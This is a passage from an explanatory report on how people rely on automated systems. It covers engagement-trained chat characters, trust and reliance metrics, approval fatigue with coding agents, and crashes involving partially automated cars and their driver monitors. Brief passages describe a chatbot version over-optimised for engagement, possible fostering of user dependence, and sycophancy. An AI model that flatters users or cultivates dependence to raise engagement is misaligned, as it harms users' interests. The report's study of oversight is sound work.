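Ratings alone can't show which changes in preference are good. Suppose Bob's ratings came from a child who hates the first violin lesson and loves every later one. The mathematics would be the same, but most parents would be delighted. The two cases differ in how the change happened and whether the new preference is a good one to have, and a record of approval contains neither. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of whose wishes count.

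### How companies use user feedback in 2026

Published accounts suggest that companies still want users' feedback but are wary of using it as the main reward. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. In its training summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI does not specify how much users' clicks count.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes 15 versions of a model behind the company's AI chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated aim was engagement, measured by how regularly and how much people used the characters. However, the main reward came from a reward model trained on the choices of paid annotators, who picked the more engaging of two replies.

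The researchers also trained models to predict users' reactions, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, "love" emojis, and whether someone continued the conversation within ten minutes. These signals stayed noisy despite heavy filtering. The researchers used only the predictions of thumbs-up clicks and continued conversations, and only to select examples for fine-tuning. They describe how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning as an open research question.

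Version 12 was over-optimised despite the annotators' choices. The reward model trained on conversations from the public product preferred it to its predecessor 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50–65%, while the one trained on internal conversations preferred it only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, people used the characters 2.9% less. Version 12 also used far more emojis. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning.

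Each step of Meta's reinforcement learning is based on a single reply, which is a very short horizon. But Meta also ran seven-day A/B tests on new versions, and seven of the eight it deployed after the launch raised engagement. Choosing versions this way is also optimisation, over a horizon of a week. If a version made people more dependent on its companionship, that would count as success in the test, even though no single training step had rewarded it. Nie and colleagues did not test for this. The main measures of replies they list include needless refusals, preachiness and positive sentiment, but not agreement with users' false beliefs. Positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60% of replies.

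## Trust, reliance and how to measure them

A thumbs-up records what a user thought of a reply, not whether they acted on it. People can ignore an answer they liked, or follow a program all day despite disliking it because their job leaves no time for anything else. Safety depends mostly on what users do, but researchers have often asked how they feel because questionnaires are easier to run.

### Why trust is a poor guide to reliance

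*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that researchers still build on, describes trust as an attitude produced by a person's beliefs about a system. She forms those beliefs from experience and from what others tell her. Trust encourages an intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

Trust and reliance often don't match. An operator may trust an automatic controller and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Circumstances can also lead people to rely on a system they don't trust, as when a doctor doubts an X-ray program but uses it because patients are waiting.

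Questionnaires predict behaviour to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on an AI system also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Some of the remaining variation is probably measurement error, so the true link may be stronger, but a trust score is still a weak substitute for watching what people do. It also can't show whether they followed the right advice, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* after reviewing 22 experiments, 20 of which tested novices.

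In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". Lee and See's examples of disuse include paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit. Parasuraman and Riley also used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a job without considering how this will affect the people who still do it.

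Telling people to trust a system more, or less, may just replace too little trust with too much, or the reverse. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when its level matches what the system can do. It has good resolution when it rises and falls noticeably with the system's ability, and good functional specificity when a person judges each function separately. If a car steers well on motorways and badly on country roads, a driver who trusts it equally on both may have about the right level of trust on average, but he will trust it too little on motorways and too much on country roads.

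### Automation bias and complacency

Automation bias occurs when a person wrongly weighs the system's advice against what she can see for herself, while complacency is a failure to monitor properly, as when a driver stops watching the road.

Automation bias and complacency can both lead to errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice. For example, a doctor might look at an X-ray and treat the patient for a shadow that the system wrongly outlined. Automation bias is a more likely explanation for this error than complacency, because she did look at the X-ray.

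It can be hard to tell the two faults apart afterwards. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. This was an error of omission, but we can't tell from the grounding alone whether the officers neglected their other instruments or looked at them and believed the navigation system anyway. The remedy depends on which happened, because a reminder to check the instruments would help only officers who had neglected them.

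A missed failure doesn't prove that an operator was complacent. A control-room operator with forty gauges can't watch them all at once, and even a sensible schedule of checks will miss some failures. To call her complacent, a researcher needs a standard for how often she should have checked each gauge, which depends on how often it goes wrong and how much harm follows.

### The two rates of appropriate reliance

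People rely on advice appropriately when they follow it if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed measuring this with two rates. A person first answers alone, then sees the system's advice and gives a final answer. The first rate, relative AI reliance, covers the cases where she was wrong and the system was right:

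$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases where she switched to the right answer}}{\text{cases where she was wrong and the system was right}}$$

The second, relative self-reliance, covers the cases where she was right and the system was wrong:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases where she kept her right answer}}{\text{cases where she was right and the system was wrong}}$$

Suppose a person and a system each judge 100 cases with two possible answers. The system is right in 80 and the person alone in 70, and their errors are independent. Both are then right in 56 cases (80% of 70), and the rest follow by subtraction. The table compares two people who switch equally often when they should but differ in how often they hold firm:

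| | Cases | Final answers right, first person | Final answers right, second person | Final answers right, perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the system right | 24 | 18 | 18 | 24 |
| Only the person right | 14 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| Neither right | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 81 | 78 | 94 |

Both people switch to the system's answer in 18 of the 24 cases, a RAIR of 75%. The first keeps the initial answer in 7 of the 14, an RSR of 50%, and gets 81 right overall, one more than the system alone. The second keeps the initial answer in only 4 of the 14, an RSR of 29%, and gets 78 right overall, so she would have done better to follow the system every time.

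Compared with always following the system, a person loses a case each time she fails to switch to a correct answer and gains one each time she correctly keeps her own. Both people fail to switch in 6 cases, so each must keep her own answer in more than 6 of the 14 cases where she is right to come out ahead. This is difficult because she doesn't know which cases those are. She sees 38 disagreements, and the system is right in 24 of them, or 63%. Unless something about a case hints at who is right, her best policy is to give in every time, which gets 80 cases right. Improving on that, up to the maximum of 94, requires telling good advice from bad.

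The gap also depends on the person and the system making different mistakes. If the system were right in every case the person got right, plus ten more, she could not correct any of its errors, and even choosing perfectly between their answers would get only 80 right.

A researcher who measured only how often people agree with a system would miss all this. In the example, the first person's final answers match the system's in 87 cases and the second person's match in 90, so the researcher would find that the second person relies more, but not that she does worse.

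A general rise in trust tends to push the two rates in opposite directions, because people who accept advice more readily do so whether it is good or bad. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples produced a higher RAIR than explanations based on features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation. The uncertainty ranges were wide for both differences (0.3–32.9% and 1.0–24.6%), so the directions are clearer than the sizes. A single combined score can hide such a trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but people were no better at overriding wrong advice, which they did 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

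A weakness of the two rates is that they require people to give an answer before seeing the advice. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed took people through the decision in several steps, but many real users see the advice straight away, like the doctor whose screen already has an outline on it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that people agree with an AI system more readily when they see its decision before forming their own. Experiments that ask for an answer first may therefore underestimate how much people over-rely on AI at work.

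### When it pays to defer

A person can know exactly how accurate she and the system are and still accept advice that is worse than her own judgement. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show why with a short calculation. Let γ be what a person gains from a right answer, β what she loses from a wrong one, and λ the cost to her of working the case out herself. If she accepts the advice, her expected payoff is

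$$P_{AI}\,\gamma - (1 - P_{AI})\,\beta$$

where P<sub>AI</sub> is the system's chance of being right. If she works it out, the payoff has the same form with her own chance, P<sub>H</sub>, minus the effort:

$$P_H\,\gamma - (1 - P_H)\,\beta - \lambda$$

Accepting is at least as good for her when

$$P_{AI} \ge P_H - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma + \beta}$$

The system therefore doesn't have to be as accurate as she is. Its accuracy can be lower than hers by up to her effort divided by the stakes, where the stakes are how much better a right answer is for her than a wrong one.

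Suppose a clerk who checks invoices is right 90% of the time, and the system advising her is right 85% of the time. She gains £1 for a right answer and loses £1 for a wrong one, and a proper check takes effort she values at 20p. She does better by accepting the system's advice whenever its accuracy is above 0.90 − 0.20/2, or 80%, so she accepts it. This earns her 70p per invoice on average, compared with 60p for checking. Over 1,000 invoices she is £100 better off and makes 50 more mistakes. If each mistake costs her employer £50, the extra mistakes cost the company £2,500.

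If the clerk had to pay the £50 herself, her threshold would rise to 89.6% and she would check every invoice. She defers because an error costs her less than it costs everyone else, so urging her to be more careful wouldn't remove the cause.

Holstein and colleagues call this structural over-reliance. But people shouldn't always be expected to make the extra effort, because saving it can benefit others. If the doctor could spend ten extra minutes either on one film or on a patient with chest pain, choosing the patient may be best for the patients as a group. By the same formula, the doctor should then defer even when λ and the stakes include everybody's interests.

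The researchers also ran an experiment in which 180 people had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted pictures, with the system's confidence on display. Sixty of them worked under ordinary conditions, earning 6p for each right answer whether they accepted the system's suggestion or worked it out themselves. The others could earn bonuses for independent work. The ordinary group accepted the suggestion without trying 73% of the time on pictures where the system outperformed people, 49% where the two were about equal, and 22% where people were better. They were clearly selective, but they sometimes accepted suggestions where people were better and tried pictures themselves where the system was better. The researchers didn't measure how burdensome each person found the effort, so this part of the experiment can't show whether people followed the formula.

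### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

The formula assumes that people know both accuracies. In practice they guess, and two well-known sets of experiments seem to give conflicting results about the direction of people's errors.

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described "algorithm aversion" in 2015. They asked people to bet money on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had seen the model's forecasts and results were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. They had seen it make mistakes, and people lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made similar mistakes.

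In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite, "algorithm appreciation". Participants estimated things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their estimates. They moved further towards the advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

The two results are more compatible than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues' participants saw advice without learning how often it was wrong, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion among people who had seen the model err. Appreciation also weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than between an algorithm's and another person's. Professionals who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

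How much people rely on AI may also depend on the kind of question. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people are less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks, but also that AI advice influences moral judgements even when the advice is inconsistent. Here too, what people say they would accept from a machine is a poor predictor of what changes their minds.

Aversion should therefore be most common where errors are visible and users are confident in their own skill, such as on a hospital ward where a program's false alarms go off all week. Appreciation should be most common where users can't easily check the answer, which is the case for much of what people ask chat assistants. Neither tendency is necessarily a mistake. For example, preferring an algorithm to a stranger's guess is sensible if the algorithm is more accurate.

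### When the system is better than its user

If a system is right far more often than the person using it, her overriding it can easily do more harm than good. If the system's accuracy in the earlier example rises from 80% to 95% while the person's stays at 70%, only the system is right in 28.5 cases out of 100, and only the person in 3.5. If she still switches to the system's answer in three-quarters of the first group and keeps her own in half of the second, she gets about 90 right, five fewer than the system alone. She would fall short of 95 even if she kept her own answer in every case where only she was right, because she would still get about 7 wrong by not switching when only the system was right.

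*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of many experiments in which people with AI did better on average than people alone, but often worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone.

It would be odd, then, to blame someone for following a system that is more accurate than she is. If she always follows a system that is right 95% of the time, she will accept five wrong answers in every hundred, and a researcher counting over-reliance case by case will record five failures. Each is an error, but always following the system may still have been the best policy open to her. Researchers can show that a policy of reliance is bad only by comparing it with what else the person could have done.

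Her judgement can still be useful. A system that averages 95% accuracy may do badly on a particular kind of case, and an accuracy score gives a missed collapsed lung the same weight as a needless second scan. If she can recognise the few cases where she knows better, she can improve the results of even a much stronger system. She may also need to take over when it fails. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets for the situations it can't handle. Mitchell and colleagues apply this idea to AI agents in a position paper, which doesn't measure how fast people lose the skill.

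Reliance can't always be judged by comparing accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that over-reliance on language models is harder to detect, and may matter more, when people defer to them about life choices or ethics. Even if a model could predict very well which job someone will enjoy, it could still be wrong to leave the decision to it.

A stronger system also makes the person's contribution harder to measure. Peh and colleagues consider tests in which a candidate may use an AI assistant. Someone without the relevant skill can simply submit the assistant's answer, which passes with some probability c, the "AI floor". If F is the chance that a candidate has the skill to do her part, her chance of passing is

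$$P = c + (1 - c)\,F$$

and each task yields only 1 − c/P as much information about her as it would without the floor. With c at 80% and F at 50%, P is 90% and the fraction is one-ninth. An examiner would need nine times as many tasks to judge her skill equally well. The same difficulty faces a hospital that wants to know whether its doctors are still checking a very accurate program, because most days give them nothing to catch.

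### How people approve the actions of AI agents

By 2026, many programmers were supervising AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files and using other tools. Some coding agents ask for permission before taking an action. Each answer is a direct record of the programmer's reliance on the agent, and companies hold millions of these records.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in.

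That may be partly right, but the higher rate of interruptions is weak evidence of vigilance. Someone who approves each action has little need to interrupt, so the rate would probably rise once they stopped doing so, however closely they were watching. Not every interruption is a safety check, either. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, but 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

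A high approval rate is also ambiguous because it could mean that people approve commands without reading them, or that nearly all the commands are harmless and should be approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with 61% of the plans the agent presents. To find out whether people were reading the prompts, the company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

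This resembles a measurement of RSR, since it counts refusals only where refusing was right. But the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to care, and the formula for deferring predicts less checking when the stakes are low. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Even so, real users would have to be several times more careful than the testers to catch most dangerous commands.

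Experience has a similar effect on people who review agents' finished code. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who reviewed changes that coding agents proposed to public software projects in 2025. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall.

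Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, because reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely as before. But comments are a poor measure of how closely reviewers inspect code. A reviewer who finds fewer problems will write less, whether the code has improved or she has stopped looking. The agents received updates during the study, and nobody measured the quality of their code, so the reviewers' growing approval may have been partly justified.

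Developers who carefully review a coding agent's code may still approve some of its actions without a close look. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. A command that deletes data or a step that reads a password file may leave no trace in the code for a later review to catch. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or concerning practices approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users hear of more incidents and face more prompts, but knowing about the risk evidently wasn't enough to make developers review actions closely.

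Repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than trust. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) reached this conclusion in *Let the Agent Do It?* after interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying another 115. They warn designers of permission systems against treating a run of approvals as a stable preference. A program that learned from a tired user's approvals could stop asking for permission without the user having made a considered decision to allow it.

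## Drivers who supervise automated cars

A programmer can sometimes undo a bad command after approving it, but a driver whose car is heading for a stopped vehicle at 75 mph gets no second try. At that speed the car covers 100 metres every three seconds. Supervising a car with partial driving automation (Level 2) is in several ways harder than driving it.

### Why supervising is harder than driving

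Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about industrial plants and aircraft, but her argument fits cars well. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. She argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

Taking over is difficult for people who have lost practice. An experienced plant operator can move the output to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. An operator who has only watched for months may perform like the beginner. Taking over is even harder because a process that needs intervention is probably behaving unusually.

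A driver who takes over from the automation also needs to know what is going on. Operators of manually run plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act at once must act on very little information. A driver looking up from a screen has the same problem on a smaller scale, and must work out where the other cars are and how fast they are moving before choosing to brake or steer.

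Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where little happened. An alarm can be used instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. She observed that making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, if a car checks only for hands on the steering wheel, drivers can hold the wheel without paying attention to the road.

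Researchers have measured how quickly drivers can take over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. They counted the time from a warning or a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. Study averages ranged from under a second, when people had to brake for an obvious red stop sign, to almost 20 seconds, when they had a 60-second countdown. An earlier review that they cite found an overall average of about 3 seconds, and these averages for the most common time limits (the last column is a calculation from them):

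| Time available | Average take-over time | Distance covered at 75 mph before the driver acts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 1.14 seconds | 38 metres |
| 4 seconds | 2.05 seconds | 69 metres |
| 6 seconds | 2.69 seconds | 90 metres |
| 7 seconds | 3.04 seconds | 102 metres |

People act faster when they have less time, so a slow average may mean only that drivers had plenty of time. Another review in the same paper found that drivers with more time took over more slowly but better, and concluded that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver.

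Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were slower to take over from the automation when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They were faster when the warning used sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a take-over in the same experiment. Drivers on the road may go for months without a take-over, so the experiments probably underestimate how long they take to respond. Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and times varied more between drivers where the average was longer.

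Many of these experiments gave the driver a warning. A Level 2 car can fail without giving one, because it may not have detected the hazard. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, people using hands-off automation began to brake or steer significantly later than people driving manually, and had less time left before a collision when they did.

### Whether watching the road is enough

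Making drivers keep their eyes on the road does not always prevent crashes. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested this at Volvo with 106 drivers on a test track. The automation was highly reliable, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. After 30 minutes, the car in front moved out of the lane to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed into the object while looking straight at it.

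The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, but this didn't prevent the crashes either. They conclude that some drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. After the car had driven well for half an hour, these drivers presumably expected it to brake.

With 76 drivers, the true rate could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%. The setting may also have raised the observed rate, since people on a manufacturer's test track may assume that nobody would let them be hurt, and some might reasonably choose to drive over a rubbish bag. Even if the rate on real roads is much lower, the experiment shows that a driver can pass every check of eyes and hands and still fail to supervise the car properly.

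*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* argues that people assigning blame should consider what a supervising driver can do. Drivers need time to regain awareness of their surroundings, and an unexpected failure may not leave them enough.

### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them. Its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes from early 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, hit a stationary car on a motorway at night. BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped motorways as long as a camera detects that they are looking ahead.

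| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph, in a work zone |
| Braking or swerving by driver or car | None | None |
| Driver's gaze in the last 5 seconds, as recorded | On the road for 1 second | On the windscreen throughout |
| Last warning to look at the road | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
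| Deaths | 1 | 2 |

The San Antonio driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in his lane on a straight, lit stretch of road. He had a clear view of it from about 400 metres, which gave him 12 seconds at his speed. Hard braking would have stopped the Ford in under 60 metres, so he could have waited about ten seconds after the Honda came into view and still avoided it. Another driver had just come upon the same Honda and changed lanes in time, although it is harder to tell at night that a car ahead is stationary, and drivers don't expect to meet one on a quiet motorway.

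In Philadelphia, one car had broken down and the driver of another had stopped to help. Both drivers died. The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14–0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal limit of 0.08, and a test also found cannabis. The view ahead was at least 160 metres. At 72 mph, this left her about 3.3 seconds to start braking hard and still stop, barely more than the average take-over time in the review above. At the 45 mph limit, she would have had almost 7 seconds. A car that swerved out of the lane just ahead of her may have blocked her view for part of that time.

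The cars themselves did not brake, partly because Ford designed the adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic, not to slow down for stationary vehicles when travelling above 65 mph. Ford told investigators that at such speeds the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and that braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, has no such cut-off, but it acts only when the combined camera and radar signal reaches the highest level of confidence. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 out of 5. Ford said it would not expect current systems of this type to react under such conditions.

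Ford had reason to limit false braking, which is a real danger, but its choice left the driver as the main safeguard against hitting a stopped car on a motorway. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph cut-off. Someone who had often felt the car brake for traffic at lower speeds could easily have expected it to brake for the stopped car too, like the drivers on Volvo's test track.

The NTSB found over-reliance on automation in both crashes, but the evidence is stronger for San Antonio. Police found no sign that the driver was drunk, he had owned the car for nearly 12,000 miles, and he had received two warnings in the last half-minute before the crash. People also look at navigation screens in ordinary cars, but someone who is steering would soon drift out of the lane if they looked away for four seconds out of every five.

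In Philadelphia, alcohol, speed and a phone could each have contributed to a crash even in a car with no automation. Crashes involving alcohol-impaired drivers accounted for 30–32% of US traffic deaths between 2020 and 2023. The NTSB reasonably treats the causes as interacting, but nobody can tell how much the automation added. Alcohol may also have played a part in San Antonio, where the Honda driver's blood alcohol was about four times the legal limit. That might explain why he had stopped.

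### How the driver monitor failed

BlueCruise is supposed to catch inattentive drivers with a camera on the steering column that tracks their eyes and head. In the two crashed cars, it worked as follows:

1. When the driver looks away from the road, a timer starts.
2. After 5 seconds, the car shows a warning and sounds a chime. If he is looking at the instrument panel, the chime comes 3 seconds later.
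3. If he still doesn't look up, the warnings become more urgent. Finally the car slows to about 6 mph or stops.
4. If he looks at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds, the timer normally goes back to zero.

In San Antonio, the fourth step made the other three ineffective. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and glanced at the road after each look, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen, but no single look came near the 5-second limit, and the monitor classified him as attentive with medium to high confidence. Under the same rule, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.9 seconds and glance up for 0.2, keeping his eyes off the road 96% of the time without getting a warning.

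Such glances are too short to be very useful. The NTSB cites a simulator experiment in which drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard, and crashed more often. After looks of less than 1.1 seconds, drivers responded in 1.5 seconds and none crashed. People are also more likely to miss hazards when hazards are rare. In a laboratory study that showed people very brief road scenes, they missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained one. Hazards that the driver must handle are just as rare in a car that handles nearly everything itself.

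The Philadelphia monitor failed in a different way. It recorded, with high confidence, that the driver looked at the road for the whole five seconds. A picture from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding a dark rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators asked another driver, seated in the same position in the same model of car, to look at a phone held there, first upright and then sideways. Both times, the monitor classified his gaze as directed at the windscreen. The camera pointed at the driver's face, so it could register the direction of her eyes but not an object between the wheel and the windscreen.

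The NTSB could not examine her phone, so its conclusion that she was probably using it rests mainly on the picture and her failure to react. Investigators reproduced the flaw in the monitor, so the evidence for that flaw doesn't depend on whether she was using her phone. A developer who read only the monitors' output would have counted both drivers as attentive.

### Stricter tests and the recommendations

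Better monitors already exist. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, sets stricter requirements for its top ratings:

| | Monitor in the crashed Fords | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 seconds | Warning after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at 10 seconds in total within any 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count of short looks | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
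| Phone at the top of the wheel | Counted as looking at the road | Detected as phone use |

The San Antonio driver looked away for an estimated 14–20 of his last 30 seconds, well over Euro NCAP's threshold of 10. Euro NCAP's rule still might not have caught him, because he may have looked at the road for two full seconds between his two warnings, which would have restarted the count. The surviving data don't show whether he did.

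The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, also tests these monitors. It checks how accurately they track the driver's eyes and head, whether they respond when the driver holds a phone-shaped object, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can fool them. The IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports had both rated Ford's BlueCruise favourably against its rivals, so cars with weaker monitoring were also on the road.

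The NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars add up short glances over a longer period, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it, and warn drivers sooner. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, since drivers could turn it off. Another recommendation concerned speed. Ford's speed-limiting feature was optional with BlueCruise and let drivers go up to 20 mph over the limit. Even if it had been on in Philadelphia, the car could have travelled through the work zone at 65 mph.

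The board asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, to require similar monitors in all new Level 2 cars. It also repeated its call for technology that detects drunk drivers. NHTSA missed Congress's November 2024 deadline for a rule on this technology. The European Union, by contrast, has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

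These changes would address glances and phone use, but they would do less for a driver who is watching the road and waiting for the car to brake. Some designs try to prevent this by sharing the steering with the driver, who can easily adjust the car's path and feels that the car doesn't hold the lane perfectly. The NTSB cites research in which such systems kept the lane less precisely but kept drivers more engaged. This benefit disappears once the driver is allowed to let go of the wheel.

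### What drivers do, and whether crashes fall

Field studies find the same habits in drivers who haven't crashed. According to the NTSB's summary of this research, drivers using Level 2 systems handle phones and other devices more than when they drive manually, and look away from the road for longer. In one study of systems that require hands on the wheel, drivers triggered a warning for taking their hands off every 3.2 miles on average.

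Improving the system can make this worse. Drivers engaged in considerably more side activities with newer versions that steered for longer without interruption than with older ones from the same manufacturer. In a survey covering three manufacturers, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, although none of the cars was.

The NTSB says drivers learn these habits through use. A new owner may know the system's limits from the manual, but over time finds out where it works well, such as on a straight road with little traffic, and stops watching there. Some research suggests that drivers disengage mainly where they see less risk, which is sensible if those stretches are safe. But a quiet motorway can still have a stopped car on it, which the driver doesn't expect and the automated car may not detect.

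The IIHS found that Level 2 systems did not reduce crash rates. It compared Nissan and BMW models that had these systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking, and allowed for other differences, such as headlight quality. It concluded that Level 2 systems are mainly a convenience.

The car models dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result is weak evidence about hands-free systems like BlueCruise. A comparison that counts all of a car's crashes may also miss a modest benefit. If owners use the system for a fifth of their driving and it prevents a quarter of the crashes that would happen during that driving, total crashes fall by only about 5% (assuming crashes are spread evenly), which is hard to detect. A modest harm would be hard to detect for the same reason. So far, there is decent evidence that emergency braking and collision warnings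 prevent crashes, but no comparable evidence that adding automated steering prevents more.

### Counting crashes that involve automation

Reports to the regulator can't fill this gap. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was in use within the previous 30 seconds. By December 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 crashes, about 85% of the total, and Ford had reported 35. These counts don't establish whose cars crash more often, because they don't include the miles driven with the systems on. Tesla also learned of most of its crashes from data its cars sent automatically, whereas Ford's data programmes were not designed to detect such crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash when investigators called.

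A crash on this list may have nothing to do with over-reliance. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, drove straight through a junction where the road ended and into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. Fortune (2026) reports that the driver told police he had the self-driving software on. He had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system despite its name, but the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was doing more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

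The San Antonio driver did too little and let the car continue. The Katy driver controlled the speed with the accelerator, so better monitoring of his eyes might have made no difference. It is still unclear why he pressed the pedal. The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that he told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, according to the local news site Covering Katy. The Next Web presents the crash as the driver's fault rather than the software's, but the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. NHTSA has opened its own investigation.

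In September 2026, NHTSA also began investigating comma.ai, which sells a device that owners can install in an ordinary car themselves. The device runs openpilot, open-source software that steers and controls speed. In *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, Electrek journalist Fred Lambert (2026) reports that the investigation covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles, the same kind of hazard as in the BlueCruise crashes. NHTSA's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles ahead. The agency has confirmed that openpilot was on in several of the crashes, though it may not have been on in all five.

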